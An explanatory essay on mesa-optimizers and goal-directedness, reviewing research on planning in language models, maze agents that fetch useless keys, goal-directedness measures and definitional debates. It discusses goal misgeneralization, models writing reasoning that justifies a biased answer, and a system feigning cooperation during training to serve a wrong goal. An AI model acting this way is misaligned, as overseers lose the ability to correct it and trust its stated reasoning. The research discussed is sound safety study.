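A language model is a network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Each run of the network is a *pass*. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In a *language-model agent*, the program also carries out commands that the model writes, such as deleting a file, and adds the results to the text. The program may also save notes for later.

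Suppose an agent has to free 20 gigabytes on a full disk, and the model writes this before it acts:

> Deleting the old logs would free 30 GB, but the auditors need them, so I rate it 2 out of 10. Compressing the photos would free only 12 GB, so I rate it 4 out of 10. Clearing the download cache would free about 25 GB, and we can download the files again, so I rate it 9 out of 10. I'll clear the cache.

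This is a selection process in Demski's sense. The text contains three options and a score for each, and the output is the option with the highest score. The comparison is spread over dozens of passes, so no single pass has to search. One pass only has to put a number after "cache", and a later one only has to pick out the option with the highest number. The text holds the intermediate results, as paper does for someone doing a long sum.

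*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) mentions the objection that a system spending the same time on every token can't reason in a principled way by itself. A language model gets around this limit by writing, much as the Sokoban network did by pacing in circles, because a longer text gives the model more passes before it has to act.

The agent now clears the cache, which frees only 18 GB. The program adds this result to the text, and the model searches for another 2 GB to free. The loop is therefore a control process with a selection process inside it. To explain what frees the disk, it is natural to examine the loop, because a single pass through the model can't clear a cache or check the result.

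The written search matters only if the text affects the choice, and sometimes it doesn't. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others, who biased models toward a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. One could test the example above by changing the cache's rating from 9 to 1 and letting the model continue. If it still clears the cache, the ratings probably didn't determine the choice.

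### A rhyme chosen before the line

A network may prepare for words it will write much later, even without searching. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line has to end with a particular sound. Maar and colleagues divide such planning into *forward planning*, in which the network represents the coming rhyme early, and *backward planning*, in which that representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme.

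In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a rhyming second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They examined the network's *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

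When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the earlier words to fit, so "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. So the features influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

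Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few examples from one model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in each rhyme, then added it at a single word or line break. The models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

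A changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself, because a model that never planned could look back at the first line only when it needed the last word, and altering the stored sound would still change its rhyme. In a more informative test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it had led up to it. Subject matter may explain some of this, since a line about the night may well end in "light" without any planning.

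Finding a plan in the activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore requires that a feature encode a later word and that subtracting the feature affect that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, more clearly in larger models. When they swapped the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on them. This is compatible with what Maar and colleagues found, because most models seem to keep the information at the last word of the first line instead.

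*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found a simpler kind of planning in the Qwen-3 models. A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. In the models that did this correctly, a feature for "accountant" caused the "an". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

These results are good evidence for some planning within the network but weaker evidence for search. Having two candidate rhymes active at the same time looks a little like comparing options, but the experiments don't identify a step that scores them.

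### Walking through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, pursues a goal over many steps. The model received a maze as a grid of symbols, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step, it reasoned in writing, chose one move, and then received the updated grid.

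The researchers tested the agent ten times on each of 300 mazes. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to so full of walls that they contained no loops. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes, which they found with A*, a standard search algorithm.

On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Walls had a larger effect. The agent made no wrong moves in open grids, but only 66.6 percent of its moves were right in the mazes without loops. This is probably because walls made the route harder to work out, not because the agent wanted to reach the goal less.

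An agent could also do well through a lucky habit, such as preferring to go right. To test this, the researchers reflected each maze, rotated it, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start with the goal. These changes keep the maze equally difficult but can change whether a habit of going right helps. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance.

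The model's reasoning effort was set to "low" because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning about the large, dense mazes, even with 10,000 tokens. In separate trials where fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked toward dead ends it already knew about. So did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time. Newer models have since replaced it, so we can't infer from these failures what the best agents can do now.

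### The useless key

In another maze, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75 percent were toward the key.

A third maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent picked up this key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in an identical maze without the key.

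The key shouldn't have attracted an agent that was only trying to reach the goal quickly, and an agent collecting keys for their own sake should have taken far more than 17 percent of them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the instructions conflicts with something the model learned in training, such as that players make progress in games by collecting keys. On this account, the agent has something like a second, weaker goal, which affects its behavior most when pursuing it takes no extra steps.

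A more charitable explanation is that the agent had the right goal but a mistaken belief. The instructions for all these mazes explained how keys open doors, and told the agent to fetch the key first if a door was in the way. An agent that misread the grid, or took the key in case there was a door, would be trying to follow those instructions. Adding a sentence saying that the maze has no doors could help distinguish between the explanations. If the agent still went out of its way for the key, a mistaken belief would be less plausible.

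### Maps and plans inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the agent's beliefs in its activations just before and just after its written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what was in a square from the activations and the square's coordinates. With activations from before the reasoning, the probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 percent of squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, though it often missed walls.

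On 11 × 11 grids, a simpler, linear probe was right 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.7 percent for the first probe. The researchers infer that the network stores the map non-linearly. But a linear probe of this design can mark each kind of square only as one unbroken region, so it couldn't have shown scattered walls however the network stored them. The gap may therefore be partly due to the probe.

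The decoded maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, and such mistakes are consistent with trying to reach the goal. However, on every size of grid, the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the way they reduced a blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but this also gives a move more ways to count as right.

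Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate before the reasoning, when it got all of the first five right in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 percent of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes often run straight and seldom turn back.

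The probe's accuracy on the map also dropped, from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the network from the maze as a whole to the next move. Another possible explanation is that the model had written the useful parts of the map and the plan into its reasoning, where later passes could look them up. In that case, a researcher would have to look beyond these activations to find them.

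The experiments also did not establish that the network uses the information the probes decode. The researchers took activations from a maze with the agent or goal in a different place and put them into the original run. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Doing this at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model another maze. The edits to the Sokoban network are much better evidence that a decoded plan guides action.

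The causal test of Kenton and colleagues would need a different experiment, such as one that reverses the controls so that "up" moves the agent down. The instructions in the main experiment included only the current grid, not earlier moves, so the agent couldn't have learned that the controls had changed. If the program saved each move and its result, the same network could in principle detect the pattern and reverse its commands without any change to its parameters. It is less certain that it would, because in the foggy mazes the model received its history and almost never reasoned about it.

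### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Comparing an agent's route with the shortest one confuses the agent's goal with its ability to reach it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the intentional stance and measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

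Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The measure considers policies that pursue cheese with every possible degree of reliability, and are otherwise as random as possible. The one that predicts this mouse best also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

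A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

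The choice of what to measure matters especially for language models. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that output, much as the brick was a perfect maximizer. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text would be uninformative. We would have to score the disk-cleaning agent on something its text affects, such as free space on the disk, and so include the program that carries out its commands.

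### Ability that goes unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities for a given goal:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower by picking two blocks from a set of up to five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement has some error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a separate test shows the model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. It has gained 1.5 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so its score is 0.75. A model that measured badly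 but did as well as its measuring allowed would score 1.

Other tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build them despite random errors and distracting text. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores, but no model clearly achieved a full score on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower without taking them.

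Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about them. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the results shouldn't be taken as a limit on current agents. The study also left out models trained to reason at length, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions.

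A model can score low and still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips measurements could then be weighing the tower task against a goal that the instructions don't mention, as the maze agent may have done with the key.

The two measures can give different results. A clumsy agent that does its best scores high on Everitt and colleagues' measure but low on MacDermott and colleagues', because its many mistakes make its goal a poor predictor of its behaviour. Neither measure requires the agent to use search, because both depend only on behaviour.

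### Is the goal in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. On their view, a score measures how well the observer's formal model fits a system, not how much the system is directed at a goal.

Part of their argument is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. With other mice around, the best move for each depends on what the others will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical unless the observer adds assumptions. Everitt and colleagues' measure helps with some cases, such as a stone that can't move toward cheese, but the observer still has to specify the goal.

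Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw parameters which task each network had learned. Their probes did no better than chance.

That experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The networks did differ in what they had learned, and giving a network some inputs would show which task it performed. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the fault could lie in their probes. Different networks can also use similar mechanisms, since the four additional Sokoban networks developed path channels like the first one's.

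The problem of finer descriptions is more serious, but experiments can narrow down the possibilities. If we replace the cheese with a yellow ball, a mouse that wants food will soon behave differently from one that wants yellow things. The useless key likewise distinguished "reach the goal quickly" from "collect keys on the way". There will always be some descriptions that experiments have not yet distinguished, as with scientific hypotheses in general.

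One can also accept that the observer chooses what to measure without concluding that the answer is subjective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. Once we have chosen the mouse's moves and the cheese, the score of 0.19 isn't subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions behind them.

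This reply works only if we also say which system we are measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by having a tower fall while a model was building it, to see whether the model would start again. Suppose a model gives up after the first collapse, and a programmer adds one line of code that restarts the model until the tower is finished. The model is no more persistent than before, but the model and the loop together now rebuild the tower every time.

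## What should count as a mesa-optimizer

The one-line loop that rebuilds a fallen tower makes the whole system more persistent without adding any search. Training could give a network a similar habit of starting again after a failure. That habit alone wouldn't make the network a mesa-optimizer under the definition Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. Their definition requires the network to search internally for options that score high on an objective it represents. They introduced the term to describe a danger, so we can judge the definition by how well it picks out the dangerous systems.

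### Why require search?

An argument for requiring search runs as follows:

- The worst danger from a learned system is that it will competently pursue a goal nobody intended.
- A system can stay competent in new situations only if it searches.
- Therefore, the systems that search are the ones to worry about.

Hubinger and colleagues come close to presenting this as a proof. They say their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they expect search to work well in new situations. They also think an ordinary reinforcement-learning network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

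In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave a variant of the red-door example that separates two kinds of failure. A network learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. Its trainers then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the network gets lost, its abilities have failed to carry over. If it goes efficiently to the arrow instead of the exit, its abilities have carried over but the intended goal has not. Hubinger worries more about this second failure.

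A network can also kill people without pursuing any goal, for example by misreading X-rays. But it kills fewer people as it gets better at reading them, whereas a system with the wrong goal may do more damage as it becomes more capable. The claim about the worst danger is therefore reasonable, and most of the disagreement is about the rest of the argument.

### Predicting what training will produce

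Hubinger has another reason for defining optimizers by their internals. The network that looks for exits and the one that looks for green arrows behave identically in the small mazes, so they get the same training scores. Which one training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well. A bias toward simple networks, for example, selects networks by their internals, so we have to know what an optimizer looks like inside to say whether the bias favours optimizers.

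A search procedure is shorter than a table of stored answers but slower to run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalizing length to make mesa-optimizers more likely and penalizing running time to make them less likely. A behavioural definition doesn't distinguish the search from the table, so it can't yield this prediction.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether avoiding search would help if training produced a table that behaved exactly like a dangerous searcher. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to find such a table because of its size. That doesn't rule out a compact formula with the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Demski pointed out that even if such a circuit never searches, it may follow the same policy as an agent that does, and would then be just as concerning.

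It can be hard to tell whether a network meets the definition, as it was with the Sokoban network. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most were not.

Filan gave an example of how we could mistake a program's objective even when we can read its code. A bad programmer writes a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which actually finds the minimum. The program appears to maximize path length but takes the shortest path. Hubinger said that its real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest. So to identify a system's objective, we have to find a quantity inside the system and also find out how the rest of the system uses it.

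### Mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers

In 2020, Demski proposed the terms *mesa-searcher* and *mesa-controller*. A mesa-searcher is a learned system that runs an internal search for ways to achieve an objective. Mesa-controller is the broader term and covers any learned system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by searching, following thermostat-like rules or using memorized responses.

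In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski argued that "mesa-optimizer" should cover mesa-controllers as well as mesa-searchers, because the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, whatever algorithm they run. If mesa-controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they will be easier to guard against, but that is no reason to exclude them from the definition.

One argument that they are less dangerous is that their competence has no obvious source. Training does not reward a network for memorizing good strategies for a goal it was never trained on. Demski replies that a realistic network compresses its strategies instead of storing them one by one, and that compressed strategies also apply to new situations, sometimes in ways that serve the wrong goal.

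Demski also doubts that we can say where search ends, and describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search through cleverer methods to lookup tables. The cart from the earlier example shows how gradual it is. The controller has to find the push *u* that minimizes (*x* + *u*)² + *u*² when the cart is at position *x*, which we can take to be between −2 and 2. It could do this in several ways:

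- It could try all 2,001 pushes from −1 to 1, as the searching controller does.
- It could check whether the cost is rising or falling at the middle of the range, keep the half that contains the minimum, and repeat. Eleven checks narrow the range to about a thousandth.
- It could use Newton's method, which improves a guess by subtracting the slope of the cost divided by its curvature. For a first guess of 0, the slope is 2*x* and the curvature is 4, so the new guess is −2*x*/4.
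- It could use the stored formula, −*x*/2.
- It could look up the nearest position in a table.

The strict definition clearly covers the first method and excludes the last. It presumably covers Newton's method too, because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and both methods improve a guess step by step. The definition excludes the formula, but here Newton's method reaches the exact answer in one step, by arithmetic that amounts to the formula. It would be strange if how dangerous a system is depended on which of the two it used.

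Newton's method can work out the new slope and curvature if somebody changes the objective function, but only because it takes that function as an input. A formula can also take the function as an input.

Recent arguments that competence requires something like search support a similar conclusion. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that a system with useful superhuman abilities must have some model of why its actions lead to certain outcomes, and choose its actions because of the outcome it is meant to bring about. Only such a system, Gillen says, can succeed when it meets new obstacles. This is a good argument for a world model and for planning. But the maze robot with the wires meets both conditions without scoring any routes, and if a door closes in front of it, the current takes another route.

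Demski's view of deception has also changed. In 2019, Demski thought that a controller without search couldn't plan a treacherous turn. In the 2021 post, Demski points out that a system can store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by calculation. If such a system has the wrong goal during training, training can raise its score by correcting the goal, or by improving its knowledge until it works out that cooperating for now serves the goal it already has. The system can do this without going through a list of plans, so we can't assume that systems without search are safe from deception.

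### Networks that go on learning

Some networks keep getting better at a task after training has fixed their parameters. For example, a network trained on many sets of slot machines will try the machines in a new set and then stay with the one that pays best, storing what it learns in its activations. Demski worried that such networks might contain their own learning algorithm, which could adapt to new situations and produce clever behaviour that no thermostat-like rule would.

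Demski also gave an example that makes the worry less clear-cut. Suppose a network predicts the weather in a place where rainy days always come in pairs. After one rainy day it predicts another, and nobody would call this learning. Now suppose rainy spells vary in length, and rain becomes more likely the longer a spell has lasted. The network's predictions of rain will get better as it sees more rainy days in a row, even though it is still only applying a fixed rule. If the patterns drift over the years, a good predictor has to infer from recent weather which pattern now holds.

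A short formula can do part of this. If rain has followed *r* of the last *n* rainy days, the network could put the chance of rain after the next one at

(*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no observations, this formula gives 50 percent. If rain followed eight of the last ten rainy days, it gives 9/12, or 75 percent. Its predictions adapt to the climate even though the formula never changes. Demski thinks that with enough variety, it may be easier for a network to learn a general method of adapting than to learn every pattern separately. He would call only a network with such a method a *mesa-learner*.

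Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that none of this should be surprising, because a good policy for unknown slot machines has to respond to their payouts, just as a Pong-playing program has to respond to the ball's position. One comment in the same discussion describes the difference between a good predictive model and a learning algorithm as a matter of degree, like the difference between warm and hot water.

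Even if it is a matter of degree, the degree matters. When somebody crossed the cart's wires, both controllers failed because they kept pushing the wrong way. A network trained on carts with normal and crossed wires could learn to make a small push, detect which way the cart moved, and reverse its later pushes if necessary. It would need only one stored bit and no search. It would also pass a version of Kenton and colleagues' causal test that the searching controller fails.

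### Do people qualify?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people clearly fail the 2019 definition, because most of the optimizing we do is implicit. That would be a problem for the definition, since people are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer that selected organisms for their genetic fitness. They say that plants only follow rules that evolution selected in advance, without trying to achieve anything, whereas human brains also run goal-directed optimization. That is why people can build computers, which are new in evolutionary terms, and can decide not to have children.

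On AXRP, Filan raised a similar difficulty with Hubinger. Filan said that he jumps at loud noises without thinking, and that he was asking questions at that moment because the interview was in his calendar. Hubinger answered that searching before every movement would take far too much computation. He said people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb but sometimes change these after careful planning, so he counts them as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example.

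That is a fair answer about search, since people do sometimes compare plans. It is less convincing about the objective, which the definition requires to be explicitly represented inside the system. Hubinger said that people have been trying for ages to say what human values are, and that he doesn't expect an answer. There may be no single part of the brain that stores them. If a scattered collection of wants and standards meets the requirement, the definition is much looser than it first appears, and it is more plausible that the Sokoban network fits it.

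A commenter on Barnett's post, who takes this looser view, thinks that all the most worrying models search internally, at least to the extent that people do, but is uncertain about it. They add that this would be useful if true, because researchers might then be able to separate a model into parts.

### The network that collects keys

Barnett's other objection is that a network can pursue the wrong thing without searching. In his example, a network moves around a maze with keys and chests. It gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there are many chests and few keys, so picking up every key is a good strategy. If the network is then put in a maze with many keys and few chests, it may keep collecting keys it can't use. A small network could do this by always heading for the nearest key.

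This kind of failure is now called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced it in experiments published in 2022. They trained networks on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the networks often ran past it to the right end. Other networks, trained on a game with keys and chests, kept collecting keys they didn't need.

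These networks were small and played simple games, but the same failure has appeared in language models. In another paper from 2022, Shah and colleagues described a language model given examples that required asking for the values of two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. In 2026 experiments by Arghal and colleagues, a language-model agent picked up a useless key, though mistaken beliefs about the maze may explain that.

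Researchers recognised all these failures from behaviour, without first finding a search process inside the networks. The experiments don't rule out such a process. Leela's network represents future moves even though it runs only once per move, so a network without memory might still look ahead. But heading for the nearest key is simple enough that search seems unnecessary.

A defender of the strict definition can reply that the key collector isn't very dangerous. If we put the keys in a glass case, a network that only moves toward keys will press against the glass, while one that represents "get keys" as a goal might look for a way to open the case. Demski argues more generally in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that if a system has picked up one bad habit, we have little reason to expect others that serve the same wrong goal, unless the system represents that goal and builds its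 strategies around it.

This is the best reason to want a definition narrower than "does the wrong thing in new situations", but it supports requiring a represented goal rather than a search. A commenter on the post questions even that requirement, because many interlocking rules of thumb could serve the same function as a single central value. People who want to hide a value sometimes act on it through such rules. Hubinger similarly guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, probably had no coherent internal objective, only a large collection of rules of thumb that training had selected for winning.

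### When search is only a tool

We could try to fix the definition with a broader idea of search. NicholasKees and janus (2022) say in *Searching for Search* that their examples of search all narrow a large space of candidates to one that satisfies some criteria. People often do this by searching among constraints instead of complete solutions. Someone planning a long trip can work out that they will need to fly, and therefore get to an airport, without knowing the exact destination.

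An image classifier also narrows a huge range of possible images down to one answer. If it scores 1,000 labels and picks one, it makes a selection of about 10 bits. Yet, as NicholasKees and janus point out, this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about. The classifier doesn't pick a label to bring about an outcome, and it has no model of what would happen if it picked a different one.

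Even when a system performs search in the strict sense, the search may reveal little about what the system is for. A cleaning robot might follow two fixed rules: go to the room that has gone longest without cleaning, and return to the charger when the battery falls below 20 percent. Whenever the robot has to go somewhere, it calls a route planner. The planner compares routes by length, so it searches for options that score high on an objective. But someone who mistook the planner's objective for the robot's would conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the kitchen, when the kitchen is only its current destination.

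A system can instead have the search at its top level. Such a system would have a model of the world, a set of possible actions and a permanent goal. It would search for the plan that best serves that goal and then carry out that plan's first action. The word "mesa-optimizer" suggests this kind of system.

The difference matters for making a trained system safe by retargeting it. If we change the planner's destination from the kitchen to the hall, the cleaning robot makes one trip to the hall and then goes back to following its rules. To change what it does in general, we would have to change the rules that supply the destinations. Changing the other system's permanent goal should change everything that system does.

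A search may still contain traces of its old goal after it is given a new one. A route planner that uses A* scores each cell of a maze by adding the steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it examines the cell with the lowest total next. A cell that is 4 steps from the start and about 6 from the destination has a total of 10, so it comes before one that is 3 steps from the start and about 9 from the destination, which has a total of 12. If the estimates come from a table made for the old destination, changing the destination without changing the table will send the search the wrong way.

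A critic of retargeting raised this problem with Wentworth, who favours the approach. He replied that a planner can often produce its own estimates by solving an easier problem. If it ignores the walls, for example, it can calculate the distance to any destination from the coordinates, so the estimates change automatically with the goal. He also expects capable systems to use their search repeatedly on smaller problems. Retargeting would then only have to change the outermost goal, and the system could set its own subgoals.

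The critic also doubted that search would account for most of a capable system's ability to find good plans. A model might consider ten plans, or a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰. Picking the best of ten provides about 3 bits of selection, and picking the best of a million provides about 20. If only one plan in 10³⁰ is good enough, finding one takes about 100 bits, so the part of the system that suggests the million plans has to supply the other 80. Changing the goal the system uses to score plans may have little effect if it keeps suggesting plans that suit the old goal.

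They also disagreed about whether we could retarget an adult human's search if we could edit the brain freely. The critic didn't expect so, but Wentworth thought we probably could, because people already take on quite arbitrary tasks at work. One acquaintance's job had included housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he said the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because it would pursue a single target all the time, while most people rely mainly on stored habits.

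### Other places to draw the line

Richard Ngo objected that the term "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy, and suggested saying "competent policy" instead. In response, Demski added the condition that the system must not be totally myopic. A system that answers today's question so as to influence tomorrow's steers the world in a particular direction, while one that answers each question with no regard to anything later does not, though its answers may still be harmful. Demski wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic", and the boundary is hard to draw because a short-sighted policy can still have lasting effects.

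In the same discussion, Demski mentioned once defining an agent as both a searcher and a controller, meaning something that uses an internal search to accomplish a task in the outside world. This definition excludes simulated annealing, thermostats and bacteria, and Demski conceded that it might be too restrictive. Another participant liked it and remarked that evolution searches by repeated control, while people control by repeated search.

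The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on planning. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes *agentic planning* as using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His *Scheming AIs* (2023) also distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean system keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, so the same machinery could serve another goal. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, drives and rules of thumb. People seem to be messy, and many trained networks may be too.

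The table compares these proposals, as applied to learned systems.

| Proposal | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition (Hubinger and colleagues) | Networks that search for options scoring high on an objective they represent | Key collectors, planning by formula, and perhaps people |
| Mesa-controller (Demski, 2020) | Anything that steers effectively, with or without search | Only systems that steer badly or not at all |
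| Non-myopic competence (Demski, 2021) | Effective systems whose behaviour takes later effects into account | Systems that treat each answer as the end of the matter |
| Search plus control (Demski) | Systems that search internally and act on the world | Key collectors, planning by formula, and searches that only print a result |
| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Systems that act on plans made with a world model, by search or by formula | Key collectors and thermostat-like rules |
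| Clean goal-directedness (Carlsmith) | Systems with a separate, replaceable goal | People, probably, and other messy systems |

Agentic planning seems to best fit the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe. It includes a system that calculates its way around new obstacles and excludes the network that presses against the glass. It should allow for messy systems, since people are messy and can still pursue a bad goal very competently. Its main disadvantage is that "plan" and "world model" are about as hard to define as "search".

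None of this requires a new meaning for "mesa-optimizer". Researchers have used the strict definition since 2019, and its predictions about simplicity and running time apply specifically to search. But finding no search in a network doesn't show that the network is safe. It also helps to say which property researchers have found in a network. The Sokoban network, for example, does agentic planning on a small scale, but nobody has shown that its goal-directedness is clean.
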